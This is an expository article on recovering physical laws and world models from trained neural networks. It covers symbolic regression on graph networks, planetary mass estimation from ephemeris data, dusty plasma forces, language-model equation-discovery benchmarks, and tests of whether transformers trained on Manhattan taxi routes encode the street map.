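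The rule does better on the paper's list for the 1/r law, where it selects the full law, (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r², with a score of 0.84. The runner-up scores 0.68. Cranmer and colleagues chose the rule because it gave the best recoveries in tests on a variety of equations.

### Why the direct search fails with many bodies

Cranmer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a quantity z that depends on 100 sets of measurements x₁ to x₁₀₀ through two unknown functions:

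z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))

Suppose a program must test 10⁹ candidates for f and 10⁹ for g. A direct search has to test them in pairs, and there are 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ pairs. If a trained network has one part that computes g and another that computes f, the program can fit each part separately and test only 2 × 10⁹ candidates. At a million tests per second, the separate searches take about 33 minutes and the direct search about 32,000 years. Real programs do not try every candidate, but the comparison shows how much the split shrinks the problem.

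The researchers also tried the direct route. They gave eureqa the features of every particle in a six-body system under an inverse-square law and asked for the acceleration of particle 2 along x. The search settled on

0.426/(367y₄ − 1470) + 288,000x₁/(2080y₄ + 446y₄²) − 0.0000598x₆ − 109x₁

The formula fit poorly. It contains no masses or distances, and not even the position of particle 2. The true expression is a sum of five terms of the same form, one for each other particle, and the program had to find all five without the constraint that they share a form. A graph network imposes that constraint by using the same edge function for every edge.

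This comparison somewhat overstates the need for a network. The search on messages was given displacements and distances already computed, while the direct search used the features of each particle. An experimenter who controls the simulator could also simulate just two bodies, so that each body's acceleration came only from the other. A direct search would then involve the same few variables as a search on messages. The network becomes valuable when nobody can isolate a pair, as with the dark matter clumps in the paper's cosmology example.

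### Where direct methods work

Direct methods reduce the search in other ways. Tan and colleagues explain that AI Feynman breaks a problem into parts using strategies inspired by physics. With SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, the user supplies a library of candidate terms such as x, x² and x/r³. SINDy fits the system's rate of change as a weighted sum of these terms and drives most of the weights to zero. This is much easier than searching over all formulas, but SINDy cannot find a law whose terms are missing from the library. PySR needs only a list of operators and a limit on complexity.

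SINDy also needs the rates of change, which researchers usually estimate from noisy positions. Acceleration estimates are especially sensitive to noise because they divide a small difference between positions by the square of the time step. For example, if each recorded position of a planet on a circular orbit of 1 AU has a random error of 0.0001 AU, daily observations give a typical acceleration error of about 33 AU per year squared, when the true value is 39.5. Observations ten days apart reduce the error to about 0.33. Wider spacing works for a smooth orbit but would miss the sharp turn in a close encounter.

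Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, prove that one kind of direct method works under certain conditions. Their networks combine fractions of polynomials with functions the user chooses, such as sines. If such a network can express a law that fits, the method recovers a law consistent with the data as the measurements become complete and free of noise. To guarantee that this is the true law, the data must also rule out every alternative. Data from a single circular orbit don't meet this condition, because the distance never changes and a spring can supply the same pull as gravity.

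Direct methods are now very accurate in favourable conditions. *MorphingNet* (2026) trains a network that is itself a formula and then simplifies it. The method recovered the generating formula in 96 of the 104 cases where its library contained the necessary functions. Simplification reduced one network from 92 operations and 1,478 constants to 6 operations and 9 constants. The data had up to 50 inputs, but each formula depended on only a few combinations of them.

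Results are much weaker on LSR-Synth, a set of 129 problems about chemical reactions, population growth, oscillators and materials. It belongs to a benchmark that Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM-SRBench*, and its formulas combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, tried a fixed library of 10 to 60 simple terms and added up to five of them to a formula, one at a time. They compared the results with the best published figures:

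| Method | Within 1% of the true values | Within 0.1% | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29.5% | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| SR-Scientist, which uses a language model | 63.6% | 49.4% | 7.8% |
| Fixed library | 77.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |

The first two columns give the share of problems on which a formula came that close at more than 95% of test points. A formula, like a network, can predict accurately without matching the true law. The fixed library passed the 1% test on more than three-quarters of the problems but found the right form for only a fifth, even though the scoring ignored extra terms.

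### What the network adds and what it can distort

Besides splitting up the search, a network can clean the data. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* argues that combining messages from several neighbouring points averages out random noise that numerical differentiation would amplify. A trained network can also generate as many new examples as the search program needs. For one test problem with only about 250 validation points, *The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026) generated about 2,000 new points from its networks. Generating extra points was the most consistent way to improve the symbolic regression in its experiments.

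A network can also find the variables in which a law is simple. Tan and colleagues mixed the three variables of the Lorenz system, three short equations whose solutions are chaotic, into a much larger set of measurements. Their network learned to compress the measurements back to a few variables and to predict how these change. The extracted formulas differed from the true Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned different coordinates and partly because it had learned the motion only approximately. The formulas' solutions still traced the system's characteristic two-lobed shape.

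Approximation errors enter twice, when the network fits the data and again when the formula fits the network. Small errors can also add up over time. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), the formula that best matched the rates of change had complexity 30, but a simpler formula of complexity 23 produced whole trajectories that matched the data better.

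Cranmer and colleagues reduce the accumulated error by refitting the formula's constants to the original data. This is sensible for someone who wants the law, but only the formula's form now comes from the network.

### Does the formula describe the network?

The networks in the 2020 experiments typically approximate a curve with many short straight pieces. If an edge function approximates an inverse-square pull this way, symbolic regression will probably still return 1/r², because no other formula of similar length fits the pieces as well. The search penalises long formulas, so it leaves out the small differences between the network's function and the law. The *faithfulness* problem is that a formula can be true of the physics without describing exactly what the network computes.

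The table of candidates contains such differences. The simulations had no noise, and a bottleneck network always gives the same message for the same inputs, so the remaining error of 18.4 must come from something the network computes and the formula omits. Some of what the formula omits may be correct, since the simulator adds 0.01 to every distance to avoid infinite forces and the formula does not. The KL network is a more striking case, because it yielded the right spring law despite its poor predictions.

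The dark matter experiment shows how far a formula can diverge from the network it was extracted from. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the excess of matter around each clump, leaving the 20% of clumps with the largest excess out of the training data. They then extracted a formula from the network and fitted its constants to the same training data.

| | Error on training data | Error on the clumps left out |
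|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula is less accurate than the network on the training data and much more accurate on the clumps left out of it. This makes the formula useful for cosmology, but it also means the formula cannot describe what the network computes on those clumps. For the Lorenz system, the extracted formulas also predicted 200 new trajectories better than the network did.

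A correct formula is good evidence that the network's outputs lie close to the law on the sampled inputs, but weak evidence about how the network computes them or what it does on other inputs. An incorrect formula is also ambiguous, because it can result from the network, the search for a formula, or how the researchers extracted the forces. This ambiguity applies to the odd force laws that Vafa and colleagues obtained from a transformer trained on orbits.

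Substituting the formula for the part of the network it describes is a useful check, and SymTorch automates the replacement. But if researchers compare the altered network only with the true answers, the correct law will do well however crude the original network was. To test whether the formula faithfully describes the network, they should compare the altered network with the original. A faithful formula should reproduce the original network's mistakes, especially on inputs outside the training range.

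Researchers can also compare slopes. Two functions may have nearly the same values but different slopes, for example if one is smooth and the other has corners. *The Degeneracy Distillery* uses slopes to choose among formulas. It replaces the network's gradient with each formula's gradient and keeps the formula that changes the training loss least.

Even a formula that perfectly matches the part of the network it replaces doesn't reveal the steps inside that part. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) warns that a formula can reproduce a network's output without capturing the features the network learned. For microscope AI, this matters a great deal if people want to know what a particular model will do in a new situation, but less if they only want a law they can test against the world.

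### Language models as equation finders

A language model can propose formulas too, using the names of the variables and a description of the problem as well as the numbers. It writes the law down, so nobody has to extract it from the model's weights. But the law may have been in its training data. Shojaee and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures, and its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests recall rather than a gradual search.

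*LLM-SRBench* therefore disguises known equations by solving them for a different variable, much as one might solve Newton's law of gravitation for the distance instead of the force. Its other problems, called LSR-Synth, use partly invented formulas. The best system of 2025 solved 31.5% of the disguised equations. On LSR-Synth, *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports the right form for 10% to 13% of problems, depending on the language model, and for 5% with PySR.

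Numerical accuracy has risen much further. In *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 build a library of numerical tools and then trained a small open model to use them. The small model, which solved almost no problems without the tools, found formulas accurate to within 1% at every test point on 79.1% of LSR-Synth problems, and to within 0.1% on 71.3%.

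It is hard to tell how much scientific knowledge contributes to such scores. Yao, Yin and colleagues used a fixed library that ignores what the variables mean. Adding a language model's suggestions to it rarely solved more problems, and the suggestions helped substantially only after the researchers cut the library down to polynomials. LSR-Synth prevents a model from recalling a whole formula, but most of its formulas consist of parts that a simple search already includes.

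*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) alters real laws instead. It starts from 12 laws, including gravitation, and mutates their expression trees, for example by changing a square to a cube. It then adjusts the units of each law's constant so that the equation still makes physical sense. This produces 108 altered laws and 324 tasks. The model has to choose its own experiments, and in the harder tasks it has to infer the target quantity from indirect observations, for example by working out a force from a body's motion.

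In 2025, GPT-5 found the right form in 75.9% of tasks, but in only 40.3% of those with the hardest laws and most complex systems. Random noise at a level of 0.0001 was enough to lower GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. Access to a code interpreter helped weak models but slightly hurt strong ones, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the strong models began refining a passable formula too early.

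The newest results come from Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. Their program, EpiCompass, makes a model keep a record of its hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and the questions still open. They compared it with a simple loop of reasoning and experiment on *NewtonBench*:

| Model | All tasks, simple loop | All tasks, EpiCompass | Hardest tasks, simple loop | Hardest tasks, EpiCompass |
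|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

These models are all fairly small, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do, but their errors are informative. With the simple loop, 25.1% of the Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite runs that Yu and colleagues analysed contained claims that the model's own data did not support, and in 15.7% the model kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. EpiCompass reduced these rates to 19.8% and 9.5%.

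Language models, like symbolic regression, have trouble choosing among candidate laws. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) finds that models often generate a better law than the one they select.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) comes closest to the particle experiments. A model runs experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar force laws, then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, EpiCompass cut the prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, but the explanation score fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506, so better prediction did not bring a better account of the law, even from a system that writes out its law in words.

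## Does the method work on real planets whose masses are unknown?

The particle experiments gave the network every particle's mass, but astronomers have to infer a planet's mass from how objects move. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, therefore applied the graph-network method to the Solar System without giving the network the masses. They recovered Newton's formula and good estimates of many of the masses, though they built more physics into the network than the particle experiments had.

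### Thirty years of orbits

Lemos and colleagues took their data from HORIZONS, a NASA system that supplies the positions and velocities of bodies in the Solar System. The data covered 31 bodies (the Sun, the eight planets and the 22 moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg) at 30-minute intervals from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for validation.

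The data come from HORIZONS, an ephemeris (a source of computed positions), so the paper is only partly right to describe them as real observations. Astronomers fit a gravitational model to measurements from telescopes, radar and spacecraft, then use it to calculate where each body was at each moment. The half-hourly positions therefore already follow the law that the network is supposed to find, apart from small corrections such as those for relativity, and the task does not test the method on raw telescope data. It is still harder than the particle simulations, because the masses and distances span many orders of magnitude and the data leave out asteroids and small moons.

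Each body i has one adjustable number, vᵢ, which training tunes along with the network's weights and which stays the same at all times. For each of the 465 pairs, the edge function takes the two bodies' numbers and the displacement between them, and outputs a force. The network applies this force to one body and its exact reverse to the other, then computes

aᵢ = (sum of the forces on i) / vᵢ

Han and colleagues also recommend this fixed division, which makes vᵢ act as a mass. The Sun's value is fixed at 1.

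On the validation years, the squared error was about 0.2% of the squared acceleration, so a typical error was 4% or 5%. Orbits computed from the network's accelerations drifted away from the true ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 samples of the edge function's inputs and outputs. Of more than a hundred million candidate formulas, the one with the best score was

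F = −G M₁M₂ (Δx, Δy, Δz) / r³

This is Newton's law, and the fitted value of G was also close to the true one.

Finally, they put the formula in place of the edge function and fitted the masses again:

| | With the network's edge function | With the formula in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error of the masses | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| Correlation between a body's mass error and its gravitational influence | −0.64 | −0.87 |

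With the refitted masses, the formula predicted the validation orbits as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses did.

The paper doesn't specify whether the percentages refer to the masses or to their logarithms, which the network adjusts and the plots show. For the Earth, whose mass is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's (a logarithm of −5.5), an error of 9.1% in the logarithm would make the mass wrong by a factor of about 3, and an error of 1.6% by a factor of about 1.2. The percentages seem more likely to refer to the logarithms, because the paper also reports that the method cannot estimate the masses of the least influential bodies, and a few badly wrong masses would push a plain average of the errors in mass well above 1.6%.

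### Why light moons are hard to weigh

A moon at distance r from a planet of mass M accelerates towards it at GM/r², because the moon's own mass cancels. We can therefore work out the planet's mass from the moon's path, but not the moon's mass. A moon ten times as heavy would follow the same path, as long as it was still much lighter than the planet.

The moon's mass can be detected only through its pull on other bodies. It accelerates the planet by Gm/r², and the size of this effect varies widely. Compared with the Sun's pull on Saturn, the pull of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, is about a tenth as strong, and that of Phoebe, a small and distant moon, is about one twenty-millionth as strong.

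The network can compare masses in this way before anyone knows the force law. Because it applies equal and opposite forces to the two bodies of a pair, its numbers must satisfy

vᵢ × (acceleration of i caused by j) = vⱼ × (acceleration of j caused by i)

The ratio of the accelerations thus gives the ratio of the masses, however the force depends on distance. For Saturn and Phoebe, Saturn's acceleration is too small to detect. Any mass for Phoebe too small to noticeably disturb Saturn and the other moons fits the data about equally well, so the orbits give little more than an upper limit on its mass.

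Orbits also cannot determine any mass in kilograms, because they would all stay the same if every mass doubled and G halved. Lemos and colleagues therefore had to set the Sun's mass to a fixed value, and their value of G is in units based on that mass.

To test whether weak influence explained the errors in the mass estimates, the researchers added up the gravitational potential (GM divided by distance) that each body produces at all the others. Bodies with little influence had the worst estimates. Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid have little influence because they are light. Mercury and Venus are much heavier, but they have no moons to pull on. The correlation between weak influence and error grew stronger once the formula replaced the edge function, probably because this removed the network's own approximation errors and left weak influence as the main source of error.

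The missing masses have almost no effect on the training data, so inspecting the network more closely would not help recover them. Better data can help. For example, astronomers obtained an accurate mass for Phoebe by tracking how the moon's gravity bent the path of the Cassini spacecraft as it flew past in 2004.

### How much was rediscovered?

The researchers supplied a good deal of mechanics in advance:

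| Supplied by the researchers | Found by training or by the formula search |
|---|---|
| Bodies interact in pairs, and the forces on a body add up | The force falls with the square of the distance |
| Forces depend on displacements, not on absolute positions or velocities | The force is proportional to the product of the two masses |
| Newton's second and third laws | The value of G, in units based on the Sun's mass |
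| One constant number per body, which acts as its mass | The other 30 bodies' masses, some of them poorly |
| No direction in space is special (training used randomly rotated copies of the data) | |
| Masses, distances and forces on logarithmic scales | |
| The distance r, the four arithmetic operations and a preference for short formulas | |

These assumptions leave fairly little to discover about the force. If it depends on the displacement and no direction is special, it must point along the line between the two bodies. Only its size is then unknown, as a function of two masses and a distance. The logarithmic scales make even this function simple, because Newton's law becomes

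log F = log G + log M₁ + log M₂ − 2 log r

The network thus had to learn a function that is linear in its inputs, which is about the easiest kind to learn. A force that faded exponentially with distance would have been harder, and PySR could not have expressed it with arithmetic operations alone. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they needed such assumptions to recover the law, particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and that their choice of coordinates and units made the learning easier.

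A network with much less built in can predict planets' positions very well without yielding a law. Zhang, Liu and Tu (2022), in *Exploring fundamental laws of classical mechanics via predicting the orbits of planets*, trained a general-purpose recurrent network on simulated positions of Venus, Mars and Jupiter as seen from the Earth. It predicted each position from the previous ten. Adding the Sun's position to the input cut the mean squared error by a factor of about 3,300 for Venus, 160 for Mars and 4,200 for Jupiter. Adding Jupiter's position instead made the predictions for Venus and Mars worse. The Sun's position probably helps because the Sun's apparent motion mirrors the Earth's own, so the network can subtract it and be left with a simple orbit.

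Zhang and colleagues treat this as a hint towards Copernicus' Sun-centred system. But they drew that conclusion themselves by comparing prediction errors, and the network provided neither a force law nor masses.

### A system whose force law was unknown

Lemos and colleagues present their result as a validation, since a method that recovers a known law might be trusted with an unknown one. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues at Emory University have since applied a related method to a laboratory system for which no exact force law exists. Their paper, *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, first appeared in 2023, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025.

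A dusty plasma is an ionised gas containing charged specks of dust. The researchers levitated grains about a hundredth of a millimetre across above an electrode in thin argon gas, and recorded their positions in three dimensions 200 times a second. The grains are negatively charged and repel one another, while the plasma between them weakens, or screens, the repulsion. Ions also stream downwards past each grain at more than 2 km per second and leave a positively charged wake beneath it. The wake of an upper grain attracts a lower one, with no matching pull on the upper grain. Lemos and colleagues had built in Newton's third law, but these researchers could not, because the forces between two grains at different heights are not equal and opposite.

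They did keep the second law, and split each grain's horizontal acceleration into three terms:

acceleration = (forces from other grains + force from the surroundings) / mass − γ × velocity

Here γ measures the drag of the gas. A separate small network computes each term, with forces already divided by the mass, and the networks receive different inputs to keep the terms separate. The network for pair forces receives the horizontal distance between two grains and their heights, but not their location in the chamber. The network for the surroundings receives a grain's location but nothing about the other grains. The masses were unknown, so the researchers labelled each grain with its average height, which is lower for heavier grains.

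To avoid computing accelerations directly from noisy positions, Yu and colleagues multiplied the equation of motion by a smooth weighting function that is zero at both ends of a 0.08-second window, and integrated over the window. Integration by parts moves the time derivatives from the measured positions to the weighting function, whose derivatives are known exactly.

On stretches of the recordings withheld from training, the networks predicted the accelerations with an R² above 0.99, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 10%. The total could be accurate even if the networks divided it wrongly among the three terms, so the researchers also weighed the grains in two ways.

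One estimate came from the pair forces. They fitted the standard formula for a screened electric force to the network's output for grains at equal heights:

f = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) e^(−ρ/λ), where A = qᵢqⱼ/(4πε₀mᵢ)

Here ρ is the horizontal distance, q is charge, ε₀ is a constant of nature and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the force weakens with distance. The force depends on charge, so a grain's own mass does not cancel out of its acceleration as it does under gravity. When two grains are at the same height, the forces they exert on each other are also equal and opposite, so their accelerations again give the ratio of their masses. For one pair, the mass ratio was 2.6.

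The other estimate came from the drag, which depends on a grain's diameter and so gives its mass if the grain is a sphere of known density. The two estimates agreed closely, which is good evidence that the networks had separated pair forces from drag. The agreement is weaker evidence that the overall scale of the masses is right. According to the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, reducing every mass fourfold and every charge twofold leaves the fit to the pair forces unchanged, so the researchers set the average mass to the manufacturer's figure.

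### Checking the new findings against a known law

The fits contradicted two common assumptions about dusty plasmas. Charge grew as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, which rose with gas pressure. The power would be 1/3 if grains at the same height behaved like small capacitors at the same voltage, because charge would then be proportional to diameter, and mass is proportional to diameter cubed. The screening length varied almost threefold between pairs of small and large grains, although theorists usually treat it as a property of the plasma alone.

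To find out whether the method itself could have produced these results, Yu and colleagues simulated 15 grains that obeyed both assumptions, added wakes and measurement errors, and trained the same networks on the simulated motion:

| | Set in the simulation | Recovered from the simulation | Found in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power relating charge to mass | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
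| Screening length | 0.80 mm for all grains | 0.48 to 0.52 mm | almost threefold variation |

The recovered screening length is too short, which the researchers attribute to the wakes, and the recovered charges are 5% to 10% too low. But neither error resembles the experimental findings. The method made the screening length vary only slightly with grain size, and it did not raise the power above 1/3. Because the researchers knew the simulation's law, they could measure the distortions the method introduces, which is a more direct use of a simulation than showing that the method can succeed.

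Emory University's *A new theoretical framework to unravel mysteries about many-body systems* (2025) describes the work as a rare use of AI to discover new physical laws, and quotes Justin Burton, one of its senior researchers, as calling the method "not a black box". Burton's claim is fair in that each network stands for a known term of the equation, although nobody extracted a formula from inside the networks. The claim about new laws is too strong, because the researchers fitted an existing formula and found that its parameters behave unexpectedly. Earlier experiments had already reported that the screening length grows with grain size. The steep growth of charge with mass is still unexplained. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are the obvious candidate, but they should lower the power rather than raise it.

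The simulation can only rule out distortions under the physics it includes. It has only pair forces and forces from the surroundings, which matches the networks' assumptions. In a conference abstract, Yu and Burton report that the model fails in some regimes where the force between two grains also depends on the other grains.

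## Does a model trained on taxi routes contain a map of the city?

The networks that yielded force laws had part of the answer built in, such as the rule that bodies interact in pairs, but a transformer has no such rule. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and tested whether the models had recovered the street map. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, but they did badly on tests that compare whole routes, and the researchers concluded that the models were very far from having the true map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later examined the inside of one of these models, found an accurate map, and traced the model's mistakes to errors in tracking the current position.

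### From taxi trips to sequences of turns

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street leads from one intersection to another in one of eight compass directions. No intersection has two exits in the same direction, so a starting point and a list of directions determine a route. A training sequence lists the origin, the destination, the directions (such as N, NE or W) and an end marker, but not the intersections along the way.

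Vafa and colleagues made three sets of routes and trained a small and a large transformer on each. For each set, they analysed the model that did better on held-out data, and the last column gives its size.

| Routes | How the researchers made them | Sequences | Tokens | Weights in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | shortest route for each of about 3 million real taxi trips | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million |
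| Noisy shortest paths | shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, which imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | random turns from a random start, with the end point as the destination | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

The training data did not include the origin-destination pairs used in the test. When the models always took the most probable next direction, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid. The shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time.

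### The street map as a finite automaton

A *deterministic finite automaton* is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule that maps each state and input symbol to either a next state or a rejection. Here the symbols are turns. A state combines the current intersection with the destination, because ending the trip is legal only at the destination. With 4,580 intersections, there are 4,580² (about 21 million) such states, plus one for a finished trip.

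A one-way loop around a long block makes a smaller example. Suppose it has five corners and, to keep things simple, no destinations:

| Corner | Only legal turn | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | East | B |
| B | East | C |
| C | North | D |
| D | West | E |
| E | South | A |

A and B have the same legal next turn, so it takes a sequence of two turns to distinguish them. "East, East" is legal from A but not B, and the reverse is true of "East, North".

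The *Myhill-Nerode theorem*, from the 1950s, generalises this. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If the number of equivalence classes is finite, the smallest automaton that describes the legal sequences has one state for each class. On the loop, a driver who starts at A is back at A after five turns, and the legal continuations are the same as at the start. If two histories lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after one but not the other, though it may be long.

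Vafa and colleagues use the theorem to define a *boundary* between two states. A continuation is in the boundary between state 1 and state 2 if it is legal from state 1 but becomes illegal from state 2 only at its last turn. The boundary between A and B contains just "East, East".

### Why legal next turns are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the automaton if it gives exactly the right set of legal next tokens after every possible history. But a model can predict legal next tokens almost perfectly and still be far from recovering the automaton. Their example is *cumulative Connect-4*, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column has room.

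A model that always assigns a probability of 1/7 to each column contains no information about the board. But if the board has 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so all seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the possible states. In those states, any move the model makes is legal.

Many Manhattan intersections also allow the same next turns. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 4,516 intersections by their legal turns and got only 104 groups. On one of the tests described below, the random-walk model scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues limited the test to a single next turn, but 50% when they used full continuations.

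*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) makes the same point with a walker that must reach a fixed point on a grid after 20 steps. The walker's position and the time determine the probabilities of all its possible futures, but predicting one step takes less information. Transformers and recurrent networks both reached the lowest possible prediction error, but only the transformers had a separate early stage that encoded position and time. Predicting as well as possible therefore did not determine how a network was organised internally.

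### Compression and distinction

A transformer gives every token a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues need a cut-off to decide which continuations it treats as legal. They say that a model *accepts* a continuation if every token in it has a probability above 0.01. They then compare the model's behaviour after pairs of histories.

*Sequence compression* uses two different histories of equal length that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects even one token in any of the 30. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

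*Sequence distinction* uses pairs of histories that reach different states, and it has two scores. *Recall* is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. *Precision* is the share of the model's boundary that is in fact legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

A high compression score means little if the model scores poorly on distinction. The uniform Connect-4 model accepts every continuation after every history, so its compression is perfect but its distinction recall is 0.

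| Model | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained models pass the next-turn test, and a linear probe finds the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. Only the model trained on random walks distinguishes states well, and it still fails the compression test on half the pairs.

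The random-walk model's advantage probably comes from the kind of routes it was trained on rather than the amount of training. The noisy-shortest-path model is the same size and, by Beckmann and colleagues' count, processed 8.4 billion tokens over five passes, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. Random walks include streets that efficient routes avoid, and they return to the same intersection by many different paths.

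A transformer can do well on all three scores. Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing models of the board game Othello. One trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall. The other, trained on championship games, scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27.

### Redrawing the map from the routes

To picture what had gone wrong, Vafa and colleagues generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and tried to draw a map on which those routes would be possible. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and no streets. It follows each route and adds the real street whenever one exists in the stated direction. If none exists, it adds a made-up street to whichever intersection within half a mile lets the route continue longest.

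The map for the random-walk model contains streets labelled "northwest" that head east, and many that would need flyovers to cross other streets. Limited to four exits per intersection and half-mile streets, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. Raising the limits to eight exits and one-mile streets reduced this to 1,323, but the map was still tangled. The map is one way of reconciling contradictory routes, so an invented street need not correspond to anything inside the network.

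As a control, the researchers relabelled one direction in 20% of a set of valid routes, to match the share of the transformer's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the transformer's routes. They conclude that the transformer is not just making occasional transcription errors from a correct map.

The control is convincing about isolated errors, but the network could still have a correct map and a wrong internal estimate of its position. After a relabelled turn, the rest of the route still fits the real streets, so the algorithm can account for the error by adding one short false street to the next corner. If the network's position estimate jumps to another part of the city, the later turns may fit that part instead, and the algorithm then has to add a much stranger street to connect the two parts of the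 route.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models could still produce valid routes when forced to take detours. With a fixed probability at each turn, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% without detours to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour per turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance.

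The fall at 1% is about as large as it could have been. Routes in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns, and 0.99³⁸ is 0.68, so about two-thirds of routes would contain no detour. The model seems to have failed on nearly every route that contained one.

The random-walk model was far more robust to detours. It produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were random detours, and 74% when three-quarters were. When each detour was instead the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the figures were 93% and 51%.

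The researchers attribute this fragility to an incoherent map. The training data may also contribute, because shortest paths never include a wrong turn, so the shortest-path model had no examples of recovering from one. Detours are still a useful test because, like doubling a star's mass in the orbit testbed, they separate models that agree on ordinary cases.

### How much do the scores depend on the test?

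The cut-off of 0.01 is arbitrary, and the random-walk model's compression score depends heavily on it. Vafa and colleagues reran the tests on smaller samples with other values:

| Cut-off | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They call the conclusion stable because no cut-off gives good scores in every column. This supports the claim that the model lacks a perfect map, but at a cut-off of 0.0001 the model comes much closer to one than the headline score of 0.50 suggests. Many of the failures at 0.01 must involve turns the model gives a small probability after one history, rather than turns it rules out.

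Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to the need for any such cut-off. They also note that no learner can be sure of recovering a whole language from samples alone, even one that a finite automaton can describe. They therefore ask only whether a model is *sound*, meaning that its chosen next move is legal after every legal history, and look for legal histories after which it chooses an illegal move.

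They applied this test to 24 chess models, and none was sound. One of the better ones, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability. When the opponent instead chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply, the figure was 97%. This approach avoids the cut-off, but a search for the worst case is a poor measure of how much of the rules a model has learned.

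Compression is also very strict. The model must accept all 1,500 tokens in thirty 50-token continuations. If rejections occurred at random, a rate of about one in 2,200 tokens would fail half the pairs. A score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with almost complete agreement between the two histories. A high score is still possible, as the synthetic Othello model shows, but the strictness makes the score a poor measure of how much of a map is wrong.

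An ideal model trained on shortest paths should also give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The distinction test counts this as a failure to accept a legal continuation, so some of the low recall in the shortest-path models may reflect what they were trained to predict rather than missing information about the streets. Balogh and Jelasity note the same problem in chess, where a model trained on good games has no way to tell illegal moves from bad ones.

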